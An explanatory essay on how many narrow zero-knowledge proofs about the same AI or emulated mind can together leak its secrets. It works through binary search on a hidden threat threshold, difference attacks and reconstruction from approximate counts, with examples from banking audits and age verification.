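# Cumulative information leakage from many narrow proofs about the same mind

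## What does a zero-knowledge proof about a mind reveal?

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic procedure by which one party, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. It remained mostly theoretical for a long time, but some blockchains now use it to hide payment details, and firms have built products that use it to check a customer's finances without seeing the accounts. More speculatively, a digital mind, meaning an AI system or an emulated human brain that runs as software, might use it to prove "I will keep this agreement" to a partner who has no reason to trust it, without revealing its reasons or what would make it break its word.

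A proof of this kind reveals one fact. But a mind that deals with many partners would prove many facts about itself, and anyone who collects them may work out things that no single proof revealed. This is cumulative leakage, and flawless cryptography does not prevent it. Nobody can yet prove anything about the intentions of a whole mind, so the evidence comes from theorems about secrets in general and from experiments on databases, neural networks and people. Any conclusions about future minds are inferences from that evidence.

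### Commitment and proof

Before it proves anything, the mind publishes a commitment, a value that fixes its state without revealing it. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) compares a commitment to a locked box: the prover puts a paper inside, hands over the box and keeps the key. The mind computes c = Com(M; r), where M is its state and r is a random number. The commitment must be hiding, meaning that c gives no information about M, and binding, meaning that the mind cannot later open c to a different state. Hiding requires r, because without it, if M had only 1,024 possible values, the verifier could compute the commitment to each one and see which matched c.

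Binding stops a mind from using different personalities to pass different tests. *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026), a framework for institutions that train a model together on private data, uses commitments so that later proofs and audits refer to the same hidden objects. Binding also helps a curious verifier, who can combine the answers because they all concern the same mind.

The statement is written as a public program that reads the hidden state and outputs 1 or 0, and the mind proves that the program would output 1. Bamberger and colleagues describe one way to do this with special boxes that the verifier can merge without opening them. Merging two boxes produces a third that contains the result of a simple operation on their contents. Every computer program breaks down into such operations, so the mind hands over its state in many small boxes and the verifier runs the whole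 program on them, which leaves one box containing the verdict. The mind merges its keys in the same way and gives the verifier the resulting key, which opens only this last box. The verifier uses it to confirm that the verdict is 1.

A zero-knowledge proof system needs three properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that no prover can convince the verifier of a false statement, except with negligible probability. The third property, zero knowledge, is defined indirectly.

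Bamberger and colleagues explain zero-knowledge proofs with a story adapted from a book by the mathematician Ron Aharoni. A man boasts that he can count the needles on a pine tree at a glance. To test him without learning the number, his friend pulls off a handful while he looks away, hides it, and asks him how many needles she holds. He compares the tree before and after and answers. If she might hold anything from 1 to 100 needles, a bluffer has a one in a hundred chance of guessing right, and a one in a million chance of doing so three times in a row. She learns nothing about the tree from his answers, because she could have counted the needles in her hand and written down the entire conversation without him.

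Cryptographers turn this last remark into the definition. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) gives the standard form: for every efficient verifier V\* there is an efficient procedure Sim, the simulator, such that

View of V\* [P(w) ↔ V\*(x)] ≈ Sim(x).

Here x is the public statement, w is the prover's secret, and the view is everything the verifier sees during the exchange. The sign ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two sides apart. The simulator receives x but not w. The verifier therefore can't compute anything from the real proof that it couldn't compute from the simulator's output, that is, from the fact that x is true alone. In the box example, the simulator produces a heap of identical closed boxes and one open box with a 1 in it.

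Although anyone could forge a transcript of their exchange, the mathematician believes her friend because he answered after she had closed her hand. A recording would not convince a third person, since the two could have staged it.

### Many proofs, one list of statements

The original definition of zero knowledge covers a single proof and does not guarantee that several proofs together are zero-knowledge. Goldreich and Krawczyk (1990) constructed a protocol that satisfies the definition when it runs once but violates it when it runs twice in a row. This is possible because the definition considers only verifiers who start out knowing just the statement, and by the second run the verifier also has the record of the first.

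A stronger definition, auxiliary-input zero knowledge, fixes this. It requires a simulator that works for a verifier with any prior information, provided the simulator gets the same information. The record of earlier proofs counts as prior information, so the guarantee still holds when proofs are repeated. Suppose the best efficient test distinguishes a real proof from a simulated one with an advantage of at most δ. If n real proofs are replaced with simulated ones, one at a time, each replacement changes what the test can detect by at most δ, so the real series differs from the fully simulated one by at most nδ. If δ is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a million proofs bring the total to about 2⁻⁸⁰, which is still negligible. Producing the simulated series requires only the n statements and the verifier's prior information.

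The argument assumes that the proofs run one after another. For proofs that run in parallel, Goldreich and Krawczyk found that none of the definitions known in 1990 guaranteed safety. Under a common cryptographic assumption, even auxiliary-input zero knowledge can fail when two copies run in parallel. These failures occur in particular protocols and don't show that every protocol is unsafe, but a mind that answers several verifiers at once would need a proof system that had been shown to be safe for that use.

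Under the right conditions, a thousand proofs reveal a list of a thousand true statements and nothing more. In George and colleagues' formulation of privacy, which carries over well to minds, any two secrets that satisfy the same rule and lead to the same public information produce proofs that no efficient verifier can tell apart. Two minds for which every statement on the list is true therefore look the same to such a verifier, however much they differ elsewhere. How well the proofs hide a particular mind depends on how many other minds fit the list.

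Repeated proofs can leak more than their authorised outputs. *BlindStep* (2026), a protocol for reasoning jointly over private data, defines the leakage of T runs as the sequence of each run's leakage, which includes public settings and error signals as well as authorised outputs. This definition covers runs whose settings the parties fixed in advance. When a later setting depends on an earlier output, *BlindStep* leaves the analysis to whoever builds the application. This gap is important for minds because a sensible verifier would ask adaptive questions, choosing each in light of the earlier answers.

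### Leakage through the statement

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes input privacy from output privacy, which is the boundary that the simulator draws. Input privacy means that others can process your information without seeing it. Output privacy means that the recipient of the result cannot use it to infer that information. An envelope gives a letter input privacy, since the postal service carries the message without reading it. Only the writer can provide output privacy, by leaving out whatever the recipient should not deduce. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency* describes two people who pour coloured water into pipes that join. Even if the pipes don't leak, someone at the outlet can tell what went in from the colour of the mixture. OpenMined does not count this as a breach of input privacy.

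A zero-knowledge proof is designed to reveal nothing beyond the truth of the statement it proves. What a verifier learns from the statement itself is called output leakage, and some of it is unavoidable. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) calculates the minimum leakage for proofs that a human, not a machine, produced a text. It measures leakage in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. If the verifier initially thinks human and machine equally likely, and the test accepts every human and wrongly accepts 5.8 percent of machines, any sound scheme must reveal at least 0.81 bits per decision. A test that revealed less would make more errors. The paper's scheme reveals one bit, the verdict, and the proof adds no further leakage.

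A statement can also reveal far more than its author intended. In *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026) built a system that proves secret software obeys a public specification in every possible run, for example that it never waits forever. The proof relies on a public certificate, a table that assigns a number to every state the software could be in. The numbers must never rise from one step to the next, and they must fall at certain steps, so the forbidden behaviour must eventually end. Neither the commitment nor the proof reveals anything about the software. But the verifier can use the table to identify every conceivable step that would break the rule and conclude that the software contains none of them, and a tighter table excludes more steps.

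Berrang and colleagues warn that in the extreme case, only one system fits the specification or the certificate, and anyone able to check the proof could in principle reconstruct the secret. They leave the user to choose a safe specification and call a systematic remedy an open problem. Their warning concerns a single proof, but a long list of specifications that are all true of one mind acts like one very detailed specification. This makes the open problem harder, because each specification on the list is harmless on its own.

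*Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) describes a small case of this accumulation. The prover shows that a logical formula has no solution while keeping the derivation, which is made of chains of reasoning steps, secret. To save memory, the prover rearranges the chains according to a public setting k. One run is zero-knowledge, but if the prover runs the protocol on the same derivation for every k from 1 up to the total number of steps, the runs together reveal exactly how many chains of each length the derivation contains. The paper therefore advises against using several values of k for one derivation. It also advises the prover to choose k before looking at the derivation, because a k chosen to suit the derivation gives away information about it.

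Proofs about ordinary software have had the same weakness. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) notes that some earlier systems required the prover to publish an upper limit on how often each loop in a program runs, which leaked information about the security flaw whose details the prover wanted to hide. A list of what proofs about a mind reveal should therefore include their settings, their limits and the choice of question.

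### Two designs for minds

The proposals made for minds so far aim to reduce the output to almost nothing. In one, agent A wants to convince agent B that it is likely to cooperate. A encrypts its own source code under a fully homomorphic scheme, which lets others compute on data without decrypting it, and sends the result to B. B runs a checking program on the encrypted code. The program outputs 1 if the code looks trustworthy and 0 if not, and signs the output with B's key, all under encryption. B returns the result to A, which decrypts it, checks that it is a single signed digit and not, say, a copy of the code, and passes it back. B recognises its own signature, which A could not have forged, and so trusts the digit.

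The protocol outputs one bit per run, but B can choose what that bit reveals. A checks only the form of the answer and never sees the program that produced it, so B can replace the question "is this agent trustworthy?" with "would this agent give in to blackmail?" and A will still decrypt the answer. A zero-knowledge proof is better in this respect, because the statement is public and the mind knows what it is about to confirm.

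A second danger is easier to fix. If equal digits always had equal encryptions, B could learn from one run what an encrypted 1 looks like, then run any number of other tests on the encrypted code it already holds and compare the encrypted results. Encryption that mixes in fresh random numbers prevents this. Neither the encryption nor the signature shows that A runs the code it sent.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a way to get a similar result with no cryptography in the exchange itself. He imagines a future economy of emulated brains, which can copy themselves cheaply. A "spur" is a copy that does one short task and then ends or retires. When one emulation wants to persuade another of something without giving its reasons, each sends a spur into a "safe". The two spurs talk there, and a single bit comes out. Hanson also imagines police spurs that search through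 private information and report only violations of the law.

He works out the arrangement in the essay *Bits Of Secrets*. His example is a person who wants to keep an associate away from a party because the associate's former partner will be there. Giving that reason would reveal that the former partner is in town and on good terms with the host. In the box, the copy of the person explains everything, the copy of the associate answers yes or no, and then the whole box disappears.

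Most of the essay's cautions are about ways that more than one bit could leak. The length of the conversation could carry a message, and so could a verdict that included a degree of confidence. Outsiders might infer what the copies had looked up by noticing which information sources had become quicker to reach. The offer to use the box is also a clue. Hanson recommends a standard running time, standard sources that nobody can observe in use, and a one-bit conclusion. He adds a judge who can void the result if one copy threatens the other, which allows three possible outcomes and raises the maximum information to about 1.6 bits.

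The safe shares a weakness with the encrypted code. The visiting copy has heard everything and chooses the answer, so it could have agreed with its original beforehand to answer a different question. The safe also requires trust in the box, while the encrypted protocol relies on mathematics. With either method, a partner who gets one bit can ask for another later.

### What nobody can state yet

Both designs assume a program, or a copy, that can recognise trustworthiness when given access to the whole mind. A zero-knowledge proof needs a stricter version of this, a public program that reads a mind's state and outputs 1 exactly when that mind intends to keep its agreement. No accepted program of this kind exists, and there is no agreed formal definition of "intends" from which to write one.

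Existing work covers only parts of this problem. Some zero-knowledge proofs concern computations over a neural network's weights. *ZKPROV* (2025), for instance, uses commitments to weights in proofs about the data behind a language model. *zk-Agreements* (2025) is closer to the opening example, since its proofs show compliance with a confidential agreement. The secret inputs are the terms and the record of what the parties did, so the proof covers conduct and not a state of mind. Berrang and colleagues' proofs do cover future behavior, because their specifications apply to every possible run. But their faster method requires someone to write the system as a set of simple linear rules, which nobody knows how to do for a mind. In their tests, that method handled about two million states within two hours.

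Researchers have worked on verifying the safety properties and outputs of AI systems, but there is little or no work on verifying what an AI chooses to disclose about itself. Even a perfect proof would show only a property of the state the prover committed to, not that the state is genuine. George and colleagues make the same point about training data.

People face the same problem without cryptography. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, use "mental proof" for observable actions that certify unobservable facts about a mind. In their account, a careful apology shows that the offender understands what went wrong, and the effort it took shows that the offender values the relationship. Such evidence is imprecise and also reveals much else about the person. A formal proof is attractive because it would establish only one fact, but for the same reason a verifier would want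 many of them.

### A mind with one threshold and 10,000 dispositions

Calculating leakage requires a specific secret, so the rest of the discussion uses an invented mind that has published one commitment to its state. The state includes a capitulation threshold, which is the smallest threat that makes the mind give in, on a scale of 1,024 levels. It also includes 10,000 private yes-or-no dispositions, such as whether the mind forgives a first offence or would report a friend.

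The mind should keep its threshold for giving in to threats secret, because an adversary who learns it knows how large a threat to make. An agent that refuses threats receives fewer of them, but refusing an enormous threat could be a disaster. The mind therefore does best if everyone believes it never gives in, even though it would give in to a terrible enough threat.

How much a verifier learns from a proof depends on what it believed before. Its prior is the probabilities it assigns to the possibilities before the proof, and its posterior is the probabilities it assigns afterwards. Suppose the prior treats all 1,024 levels as equally likely, and the mind proves that its threshold is above level 512. The posterior then leaves 512 levels, each twice as likely as before, so the verifier has gained one bit. Identifying the exact level takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

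An answer reveals more the less the verifier expected it. A proof that the threshold lies above level 2 rules out two levels and yields about 0.003 bits. Suppose the mind instead proves something a partner might want to know, that it will keep their agreement even if a third party threatens it at level 700. The statement is about the agreement, but it implies a threshold above 700. That leaves only 324 levels, so the verifier gains about 1.7 bits about the threshold. Averaged over the possible answers, weighted by their probability, a yes-or-no question yields at most one bit.

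If the verifier starts out knowing nothing about any of the dispositions, the dispositions contain 10,000 bits of information, and the whole secret part of the mind contains 10,010. A better-informed verifier has less to learn. If it knows that nine minds in ten have a certain disposition, it learns 0.47 bits on average from the answer about that disposition.

*ZK-SR117* (2026) proposes zero-knowledge proofs that a lending model meets a regulator's limits. Each proof publishes only "pass" or "fail", so ten checks every quarter reveal at most 40 bits a year. The paper reassures banks that this is far too little to reconstruct a model, but raises the concern that an attacker who looks at all the bits together might extract more than 40. That cannot happen on average, because 40 yes-or-no results carry at most 40 bits, and fewer if the results depend on one another. The reassurance is sound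 for the model as a whole, but it does not extend to any particular small secret inside it, because 40 bits are only 0.4 percent of the example mind but four times the content of its threshold.

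## How many yes-or-no proofs does it take to find one secret?

Suppose a verifier asks the mind T yes-or-no questions, and the mind proves the true answer each time. The verifier ends up with one of at most 2ᵀ possible strings of verdicts, which means two for one question, four for two questions and 1,024 for ten. This number limits what the verifier can learn, whatever the questions are about. The limit also holds for adaptive questions, because the earlier verdicts determine the next question, so the verdicts alone still describe the whole exchange.

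Before the exchange, the verifier's best guess at a secret has some probability g of being right. After T yes-or-no verdicts, its guess can depend only on those verdicts, so it has at most 2ᵀ possible guesses. Each had a prior probability of at most g, so the chance that the secret is among them is at most 2ᵀ × g. The example mind's capitulation threshold has 1,024 equally likely levels, so g is 1/1,024. Three verdicts can raise the verifier's chance to at most 8/1,024, and it needs at least ten to be sure of finding the level.

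Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, turn this idea into a general measure called maximal leakage. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which an observation can multiply someone's chance of guessing anything that depends on the secret. They prove it is at most the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, which is T bits for T yes-or-no verdicts. The same limit holds if the adversary chooses what to guess after seeing the output, gets several guesses, or only needs to come close, as long as their chance of success is compared with what the same adversary could have achieved without the output. *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage* (2019) states the same limit for randomised algorithms that run on a dataset.

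T verdicts also carry at most T bits on average, because average information never exceeds maximal leakage. But the two measures can differ greatly. In an example from Issa and colleagues, worked out here for a key of 128 random binary digits, an all-or-nothing device reveals the whole key if the last three digits are zero, and otherwise reveals only that they are not. A steady device always reveals the first 17 digits. The all-or-nothing device leaks slightly less on average, 16.2 bits against 17, but it gives an attacker at least a one in eight chance of learning the key, while the steady device leaves 111 digits to guess.

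A single proof can also reveal the whole secret. Learning that a statement with prior probability p is true gives the verifier log₂(1/p) bits, so a proof that the mind's threshold is exactly 700 gives all ten. This is consistent with the average limit of one bit per question, because the answer to "is it exactly 700?" is almost always no, and a no gives only 0.0014 bits. Averaged over both answers, the question yields 0.011 bits, though that low average doesn't protect a mind whose threshold is 700.

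### Forty verdicts, or a few hundred numbers

*ZK-SR117* uses this kind of counting to estimate 40 bits a year. One hidden model determines all 40 verdicts, and this dependence can only lower the total, although the paper gives it as a reason for concern about studying the verdicts together. Suppose the example mind proves whether its threshold is above 512 and then whether it is above 510. Each answer is worth about one bit on its own. But once the verifier knows the first answer, the second can add only whether the level is 511 or 512, so the pair carries 1.02 bits. In the same passage, *ZK-SR117* correctly explains that correlated verdicts each add less than one new bit, and it is right to treat 40 as an upper limit.

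The checks probably reveal far fewer than 40 bits, since examiners expect most banks to pass. If an examiner thinks a given check has a one in a hundred chance of failing, a pass reveals 0.01 bits and a failure reveals 6.6. The average is 0.08 bits per check, or about 3.2 bits for the year's 40 checks.

The estimate assumes that each check publishes one verdict, but the design tested in the paper publishes much more. Its fair-lending check compares a model's approval rates for white and nonwhite mortgage applicants. To keep each proof small, the bank splits 32,768 applications into 32 chunks of 1,024 and proves the raw counts for each group in each chunk. Anyone can then add up the published counts and calculate the gap in approval rates.

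An average chunk contains about 193 nonwhite and 831 white applicants. If the published counts are the numbers of approvals in each group, the pair can take about 161,000 different values. One check in one quarter can therefore reveal up to 17.3 bits per chunk, or up to 554 bits across all 32 chunks. An examiner who can roughly predict the approval rates will learn much less, but the limit of one bit per check no longer applies.

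*ZK-SR117* acknowledges that zero knowledge does not limit what the counts reveal, and refers the reader to its leakage estimate for that. But the estimate covers only pass-or-fail verdicts, and the paper leaves the publication of actual values as a future extension. The bank could probably close this gap by keeping the counts hidden and adding one more proof, which sums them and reveals only whether the total is within the regulator's limit.

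A correct count has to include everything the verifier can observe, which may include how long an answer takes. Issa and colleagues cite work on a common remote-login program that sends each keystroke as the user types it. An eavesdropper could use the timing of the packets alone to cut the search for a password by a factor of at least 250, about as much as eight well-chosen yes-or-no questions would.

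### Finding the threshold

Revealing the threshold with certainty takes at least ten proofs, and ten are enough. The verifier uses binary search, which halves the remaining range with every question. Suppose the threshold is 700. The verifier asks whether it is above 512, and the mind proves that it is. The verifier next asks whether it is above 768, and the mind proves that it is not, which leaves 513 to 768. The verifier then asks about 640 (yes), 704 (no), 672 (yes), 688 (yes), 696 (yes), 700 (no), 698 (yes) and 699 (yes), which leaves only 700.

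Partners can ask all of these questions without mentioning the threshold. "Would you keep our agreement if someone threatened you at level 640?" is a reasonable question for a partner, and a proof of yes shows that the threshold is above 640. Ten partners could ask one question each and combine the answers.

An extortionist could also stop after the fourth answer, when the range is 641 to 704. A threat at level 704 is then certain to work and is at most 63 levels higher than necessary.

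Binary search is fast because it is adaptive. If the verifier must submit all its questions before hearing any answer, and may ask only whether the threshold is above some level, it needs 1,023 questions to be sure, one for each pair of neighbouring values, because only "is it above 700?" can distinguish 700 from 701. Lecomte, Ódor and Thiran (2020), in *The power of adaptivity in source identification with time queries*, point out that adaptive questions have this advantage because of the restriction to "above or below". If the verifier may ask whether the secret belongs to any set it chooses, fixed questions work just as well.

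The verifier can number the levels from 0 to 1,023 and write each number with ten binary digits. Level 700 has the number 699, which is 1010111011. The verifier then asks whether each digit is 1. It can submit all ten questions at once, because no question depends on another's answer. The digits match the answers from binary search, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, but the questions look different. The last digit shows whether the level is even or odd, and it is hard to think of an honest reason for wanting to know that.

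A third form of question, "Is it exactly x?", is much slower. A no rules out only one level, so the verifier may need 1,023 questions even if it adapts, and needs about 512 on average. *PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) gives a general way to compare such restrictions. The verdicts sort the candidates into groups whose members the verifier cannot tell apart, and it can guess correctly for at most one member of each group. Ten exact-match questions produce at most 11 groups, so they give the verifier at most an 11 in 1,024 chance of naming the threshold, whereas ten halving questions produce 1,024 groups. The difference appears only from the second question on, because a single question of either form produces two groups and so doubles the chance of a correct guess.

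| Permitted question | Proofs needed if fixed in advance | Proofs needed if adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Is the threshold above x? | 1,023 | 10 |
| Is this binary digit of the level 1? | 10 | 10 |
| Is the threshold exactly x? | 1,023 | 1,023 |

There is a range of possibilities between exact-match questions and halving. Fraknói, Márton and colleagues (2021), in *On the Rényi–Ulam Game with Restricted Size Queries*, study a game in which each question may ask whether a secret number from 1 to n belongs to a set of at most k numbers. If nobody lies, the worst case is

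⌊n/k⌋ − 1 + ⌈log₂(k + m)⌉ questions,

where m is the remainder when n is divided by k. The formula, which they take from earlier work by Katona, describes a simple strategy. The questioner rules out k numbers at a time until few enough remain, and then halves. For 1,024 levels, sets of 16 require up to 67 questions and sets of 64 require up to 21. A rule that limits how many levels a question may single out therefore has to be strict to help much.

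The game also allows the person answering to lie a fixed number of times. One permitted lie raises the worst-case number of questions from 10 to 14 or 15 for unrestricted questions, and from 1,023 to 2,047 for exact-match questions. A mind that must prove its answers doesn't have this defence, because a sound proof rules out lying.

Designers of login systems already take these differences into account. A password check tests for an exact match, so a wrong guess gives no hint of whether it was close. Biometric checks are more exposed because they accept readings that are close enough, and an attacker might use the failures to home in on the right one. *ZK-SERIES* (2025), a login system that uses zero-knowledge proofs about biometric data, treats this kind of bisection as a threat. After a failed attempt, its app reveals nothing about the proof's structure and doesn't forward the attempt to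 the service the user wanted to enter.

A mind could also publish a fixed menu of cutoffs and refuse to answer about any others. Ten evenly spaced cutoffs divide the 1,024 levels into 11 bands of about 93 levels each. Even if thousands of verifiers ask every question on the menu and share the answers, they learn only the band, which is at most 3.5 bits. If they could choose the cutoffs freely, ten questions would give them ten bits. An extortionist can still use the band by setting a threat at the top of it.

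Denmark's digital identity wallet uses such a menu for age checks. According to *Implementing age verification with Danish digital identity wallet*, the wallet stores true-or-false answers to whether the user is over certain ages, such as 13, 15, 16 and 18, and a website can request one or more of them. These four cutoffs create five age bands, so the answers carry at most 2.3 bits. "Over 15" together with "not over 16" reveals that the user is exactly 15, while an adult reveals only that they are 18 or older. How much each user reveals therefore depends on the spacing of the cutoffs as well as their number.

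### When the verifier knows the template

So far the verifier has considered all 1,024 levels equally likely, but it might have reason to think some are more likely than others. For example, a firm that sells digital minds could build them all from one template, and copies of the same emulated brain start out identical.

The number of questions then depends on the secret's entropy, the average number of bits it contains for someone with given expectations. If level i has probability pᵢ, the entropy is

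H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ).

The entropy H of the secret equals ten bits when the 1,024 levels are equally likely and is lower otherwise. Any strategy needs at least H questions on average, and "Is it above x?" questions alone can keep the average to at most H + 2. In *Twenty (simple) questions*, Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2016) prove that adding "Is it exactly x?" lowers this bound to H + 1, which is as good a guarantee as unrestricted questions can give.

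Their strategy is to ask whether the secret is a particular value if that value has a probability above 0.3, and otherwise to ask the cutoff question that divides the remaining probability most evenly. The questioner then updates the probabilities and repeats the process.

Suppose the template sets the threshold at 700, and nine in ten minds keep that setting, while the rest are spread evenly over the other levels. The entropy falls from 10 bits to about 1.5. The verifier first asks whether the threshold is exactly 700, and nine times in ten that is enough. Otherwise it needs about ten more questions, so the average is two. With cutoff questions alone, the average would be just under three, because confirming a single level takes two cutoffs.

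Exact-match questions are the slowest way to find a secret when the verifier knows nothing about it, but they are the fastest here because the verifier can try the factory setting first. Allowing only exact-match questions therefore protects a mind with an unusual threshold but does little for one that still has the factory setting. Keeping the template secret would help, but a firm with many customers might find that difficult, and anyone who learned the thresholds of a few copies could estimate the rest.

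### Two harmless statements

Prior knowledge can also come from the mind's own earlier proofs. Wu's lecture notes *Reconstruction Attacks* (2021) describe a "difference attack", in which an employer could use statistics from a health insurer to learn about one worker. If the employer asks how many employees with a particular birthday and postcode have a certain illness, the insurer might refuse to answer because the number will be only 0 or 1. So the employer asks how many employees who joined before a certain date have the illness, and then asks the same about the following day. The answers are 417 and 418. If only one person joined on the first date, that person has the illness. Both numbers are large, and neither reveals anything about an individual until the employer subtracts one from the other.

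The same method works on the example mind's 10,000 dispositions. Suppose the mind proves that exactly 298 of its first 600 dispositions are yes. A verifier that started out knowing nothing learns about five bits from this, but almost nothing about any one disposition. The mind then proves that exactly 299 of its first 601 are yes. The verifier learns only one more bit, but that bit reveals disposition 601, which might be whether the mind would report a friend.

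Refusing to prove exact counts would not prevent this. The verifier could find the first count by binary search, with at most ten questions of the form "are more than x of them yes?", and then ask whether more than 298 of the first 601 are yes.

Two answers can reveal a secret even without counts. Suppose the verifier asks whether two of the mind's dispositions match, meaning that it would either both forgive a first offence and report a friend, or do neither. If all four combinations are equally likely, the answer reveals nothing about whether the mind would report a friend. Neither does the answer to a second question, whether it would forgive a first offence. Together, the two answers reveal whether it would report a friend. A mind that checked only whether each question gave away the secret on its own would approve both.

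The worry that studying the verdicts jointly could extract more is therefore partly justified. Several verdicts together can reveal more about one particular secret than the sum of what each reveals about it alone, but they cannot reveal more bits than there are verdicts.

*Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* describes cumulative leakage that is related to the difference attack, because each run of the protocol publishes the number of chains in the rearranged derivation. A verifier can compare these numbers across runs.

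### When the verifier writes the question

All these attacks are easier if the verifier can choose any predicate, meaning any program that reads the mind's state and returns yes or no. The verifier can then always split the remaining possibilities as evenly as their probabilities allow, and it isn't limited to questions with an innocent explanation. In the encrypted-source-code protocol, the mind never sees the programs, so the verifier could submit ten that each return a different binary digit of the threshold and describe each as a test of trustworthiness. The mind would decrypt all ten answers without knowing which secret they revealed.

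A public statement allows the mind to object, but only if it understands what the statement implies. A realistic test of trustworthiness would be a long program, and a step that changes the verdict for thresholds above 512 may be easy to hide in it. Berrang and colleagues warn that a specification can determine the hidden system. Their warning applies here on a smaller scale, because the predicate only has to determine one digit.

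Even an error message can reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question. *BlindStep* lets two parties combine private data on the assumption that no item on one side matches more than a set number of items on the other. If any item exceeds this limit, the protocol stops and reveals a single bit indicating this, but not which item exceeded it or by how much. Because the limit is a public setting, parties who reran the protocol on the same data with different limits could find the largest number of matches for any one item by binary search. The security proof covers a single run and doesn't claim to rule this out.

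Drawing the questions at random is one way to keep the verifier from choosing them. *ZK-SR117* proposes a similar method for selecting which loan applications a bank must include in a check. The random number comes from a public source that neither the bank nor the regulator controls. The regulator must also announce the dates of its checks in advance so that it can't wait for a draw that suits it. The paper proposes this design but does not test it.

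For the example mind, random cutoffs would be no more informative than fixed ones, since they don't depend on earlier answers, and ten of them would reveal at most 3.5 bits about the threshold. But random cutoffs would make the proofs less useful to honest partners. Someone who needs to know whether the mind would withstand a threat at level 640 learns little from a proof about level 212.

### Forty bits in proportion

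After 40 verdicts, a verifier with no prior knowledge still has at most a 2⁻⁹⁹⁷⁰ chance of guessing the example mind's complete secret state. The verdicts can reveal a larger share of the secret if the verifier knows the template. If each of the 10,000 dispositions independently has a 99 percent chance of matching a known default, together they contain only about 808 bits, and 40 verdicts could supply up to 5 percent of those bits.

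Ten of the 40 proofs could reveal the threshold, and the other 30 could reveal three more secrets of the same size. At the bank's rate of ten proofs a quarter, a verifier that chose its own questions would know the threshold by the end of the first quarter. If it could ask for the threshold's binary digits, it could submit all ten questions on the first day.

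## How much can be rebuilt from answers that are only approximate?

The example mind's 10,000 dispositions are a much larger secret than the ten-bit capitulation threshold. They could leak even if the mind refused every question about a single disposition and never gave the exact counts that the difference attack depends on. The mind might instead prove only rough statements about groups, such as "about 40 of these 200 dispositions are hostile". Each statement would be too vague to reveal any one disposition, but Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* that enough vague answers can reveal most of a secret.

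### Dispositions as a string of bits

Dinur and Nissim treat a database as a string of n bits. Each question is about a subset of the bits. The true answer is the number of 1s in it, and the database's owner reports that number with some error. For the example mind, n is 10,000, and a 1 could stand for the more hostile of two options. The mind can prove an answer like "about 40 of these 200" if it is stated as "between 30 and 50 of these 200", so the reported 40 is off by at most 10.

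*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) objects that this theory assumes a strict limit on the error, while many real systems add random noise that has no such limit. A proof does have such a limit, because soundness guarantees that the true count lies in the stated range. The paper also cautions that the theory doesn't make every database uniquely reconstructible. The same is true of minds, since the theorems concern most of the bits, not necessarily all.

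Applying these theorems to a mind assumes that someone can list its dispositions, each with a definite yes or no, that a public program can evaluate and count them, and that the verifier has a way to refer to each one. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, stress that an attacker doesn't have to name people in a database and can instead describe them by facts the attacker already knows, such as age and job, as long as the descriptions tell them apart. A verifier could likewise pick out situations by their stakes or by who is involved. Nobody can yet draw up a yes-or-no list for a whole mind, whose dispositions may come in degrees or change with the context. The theorems are exact for strings of bits, but they apply to minds only as far as such a list exists.

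Subset counts can also be obtained through a more natural request. A partner might ask how closely the mind matches a profile of a good ally, and the mind might prove roughly how many of its dispositions differ from the profile. *Reconstruction and Secrecy under Approximate Distance Queries* (2025) treats such distance questions as essentially equivalent to counts. Suppose the partner asks for the distance from a profile that is all 0s, then changes the profile to 1 on a subset S and asks again. If c of the dispositions in S are 1s, the distance changes by |S| − 2c. The partner knows |S|, so it can work out c from the two answers with no more error than a direct count would have. A few thousand compatibility scores against different profiles could therefore give the partner a few thousand subset counts.

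### If the verifier could ask everything

Dinur and Nissim's first theorem is that if the verifier asks about all 2ⁿ subsets and every answer is within αn of the truth, then any string that fits all the answers is wrong in at most 4αn places.

1. The verifier searches for a string whose own counts are within αn of every answer. At least one exists, because the true string qualifies.
2. Let A be the set of dispositions that are truly 1. One of the 2ⁿ questions was about exactly this set, and its true answer was |A|. The reported answer is within αn of |A|, and the guess's count is within αn of the reported answer, so the guess has at least |A| − 2αn 1s in A. It is wrong about at most 2αn of them.
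3. Another question was about everything outside A, where the true count is 0. By the same reasoning, the guess has at most 2αn 1s there, and each is a mistake.
4. The total is at most 4αn mistakes.

The verifier doesn't learn which questions made the reconstruction possible, but it doesn't need to, because it asked them all. With an error of 5 percent, each of the example mind's counts could be off by 500, and the verifier would still get at least 8,000 of the 10,000 dispositions right, compared with about 5,000 from tossing a coin for each. The guarantee holds for every possible string, so the verifier doesn't have to know what minds are usually like.

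It does rely on 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ questions, a number with 3,011 digits. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues explain why a verifier can't avoid asking a huge number of questions when errors are so large. Suppose the mind secretly picks half of its dispositions at random, answers every question from that half alone, and doubles the count. If about half of all the dispositions are 1s, its answers to even a million random questions will almost certainly stay within 500 of the truth. But those answers contain no information about the other 5,000 dispositions, so a verifier with no other information can expect to get at most about 75 percent of all the dispositions right.

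The theorem still rules out publishing a single noisy summary of a mind from which anyone could work out a fairly accurate answer to any question about any group of its dispositions. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, draws this conclusion for databases. A table that answers every subset question to within 2.5 percent determines at least 90 percent of the secret bits, however its designer added the noise. The owner therefore has to choose which questions to answer accurately.

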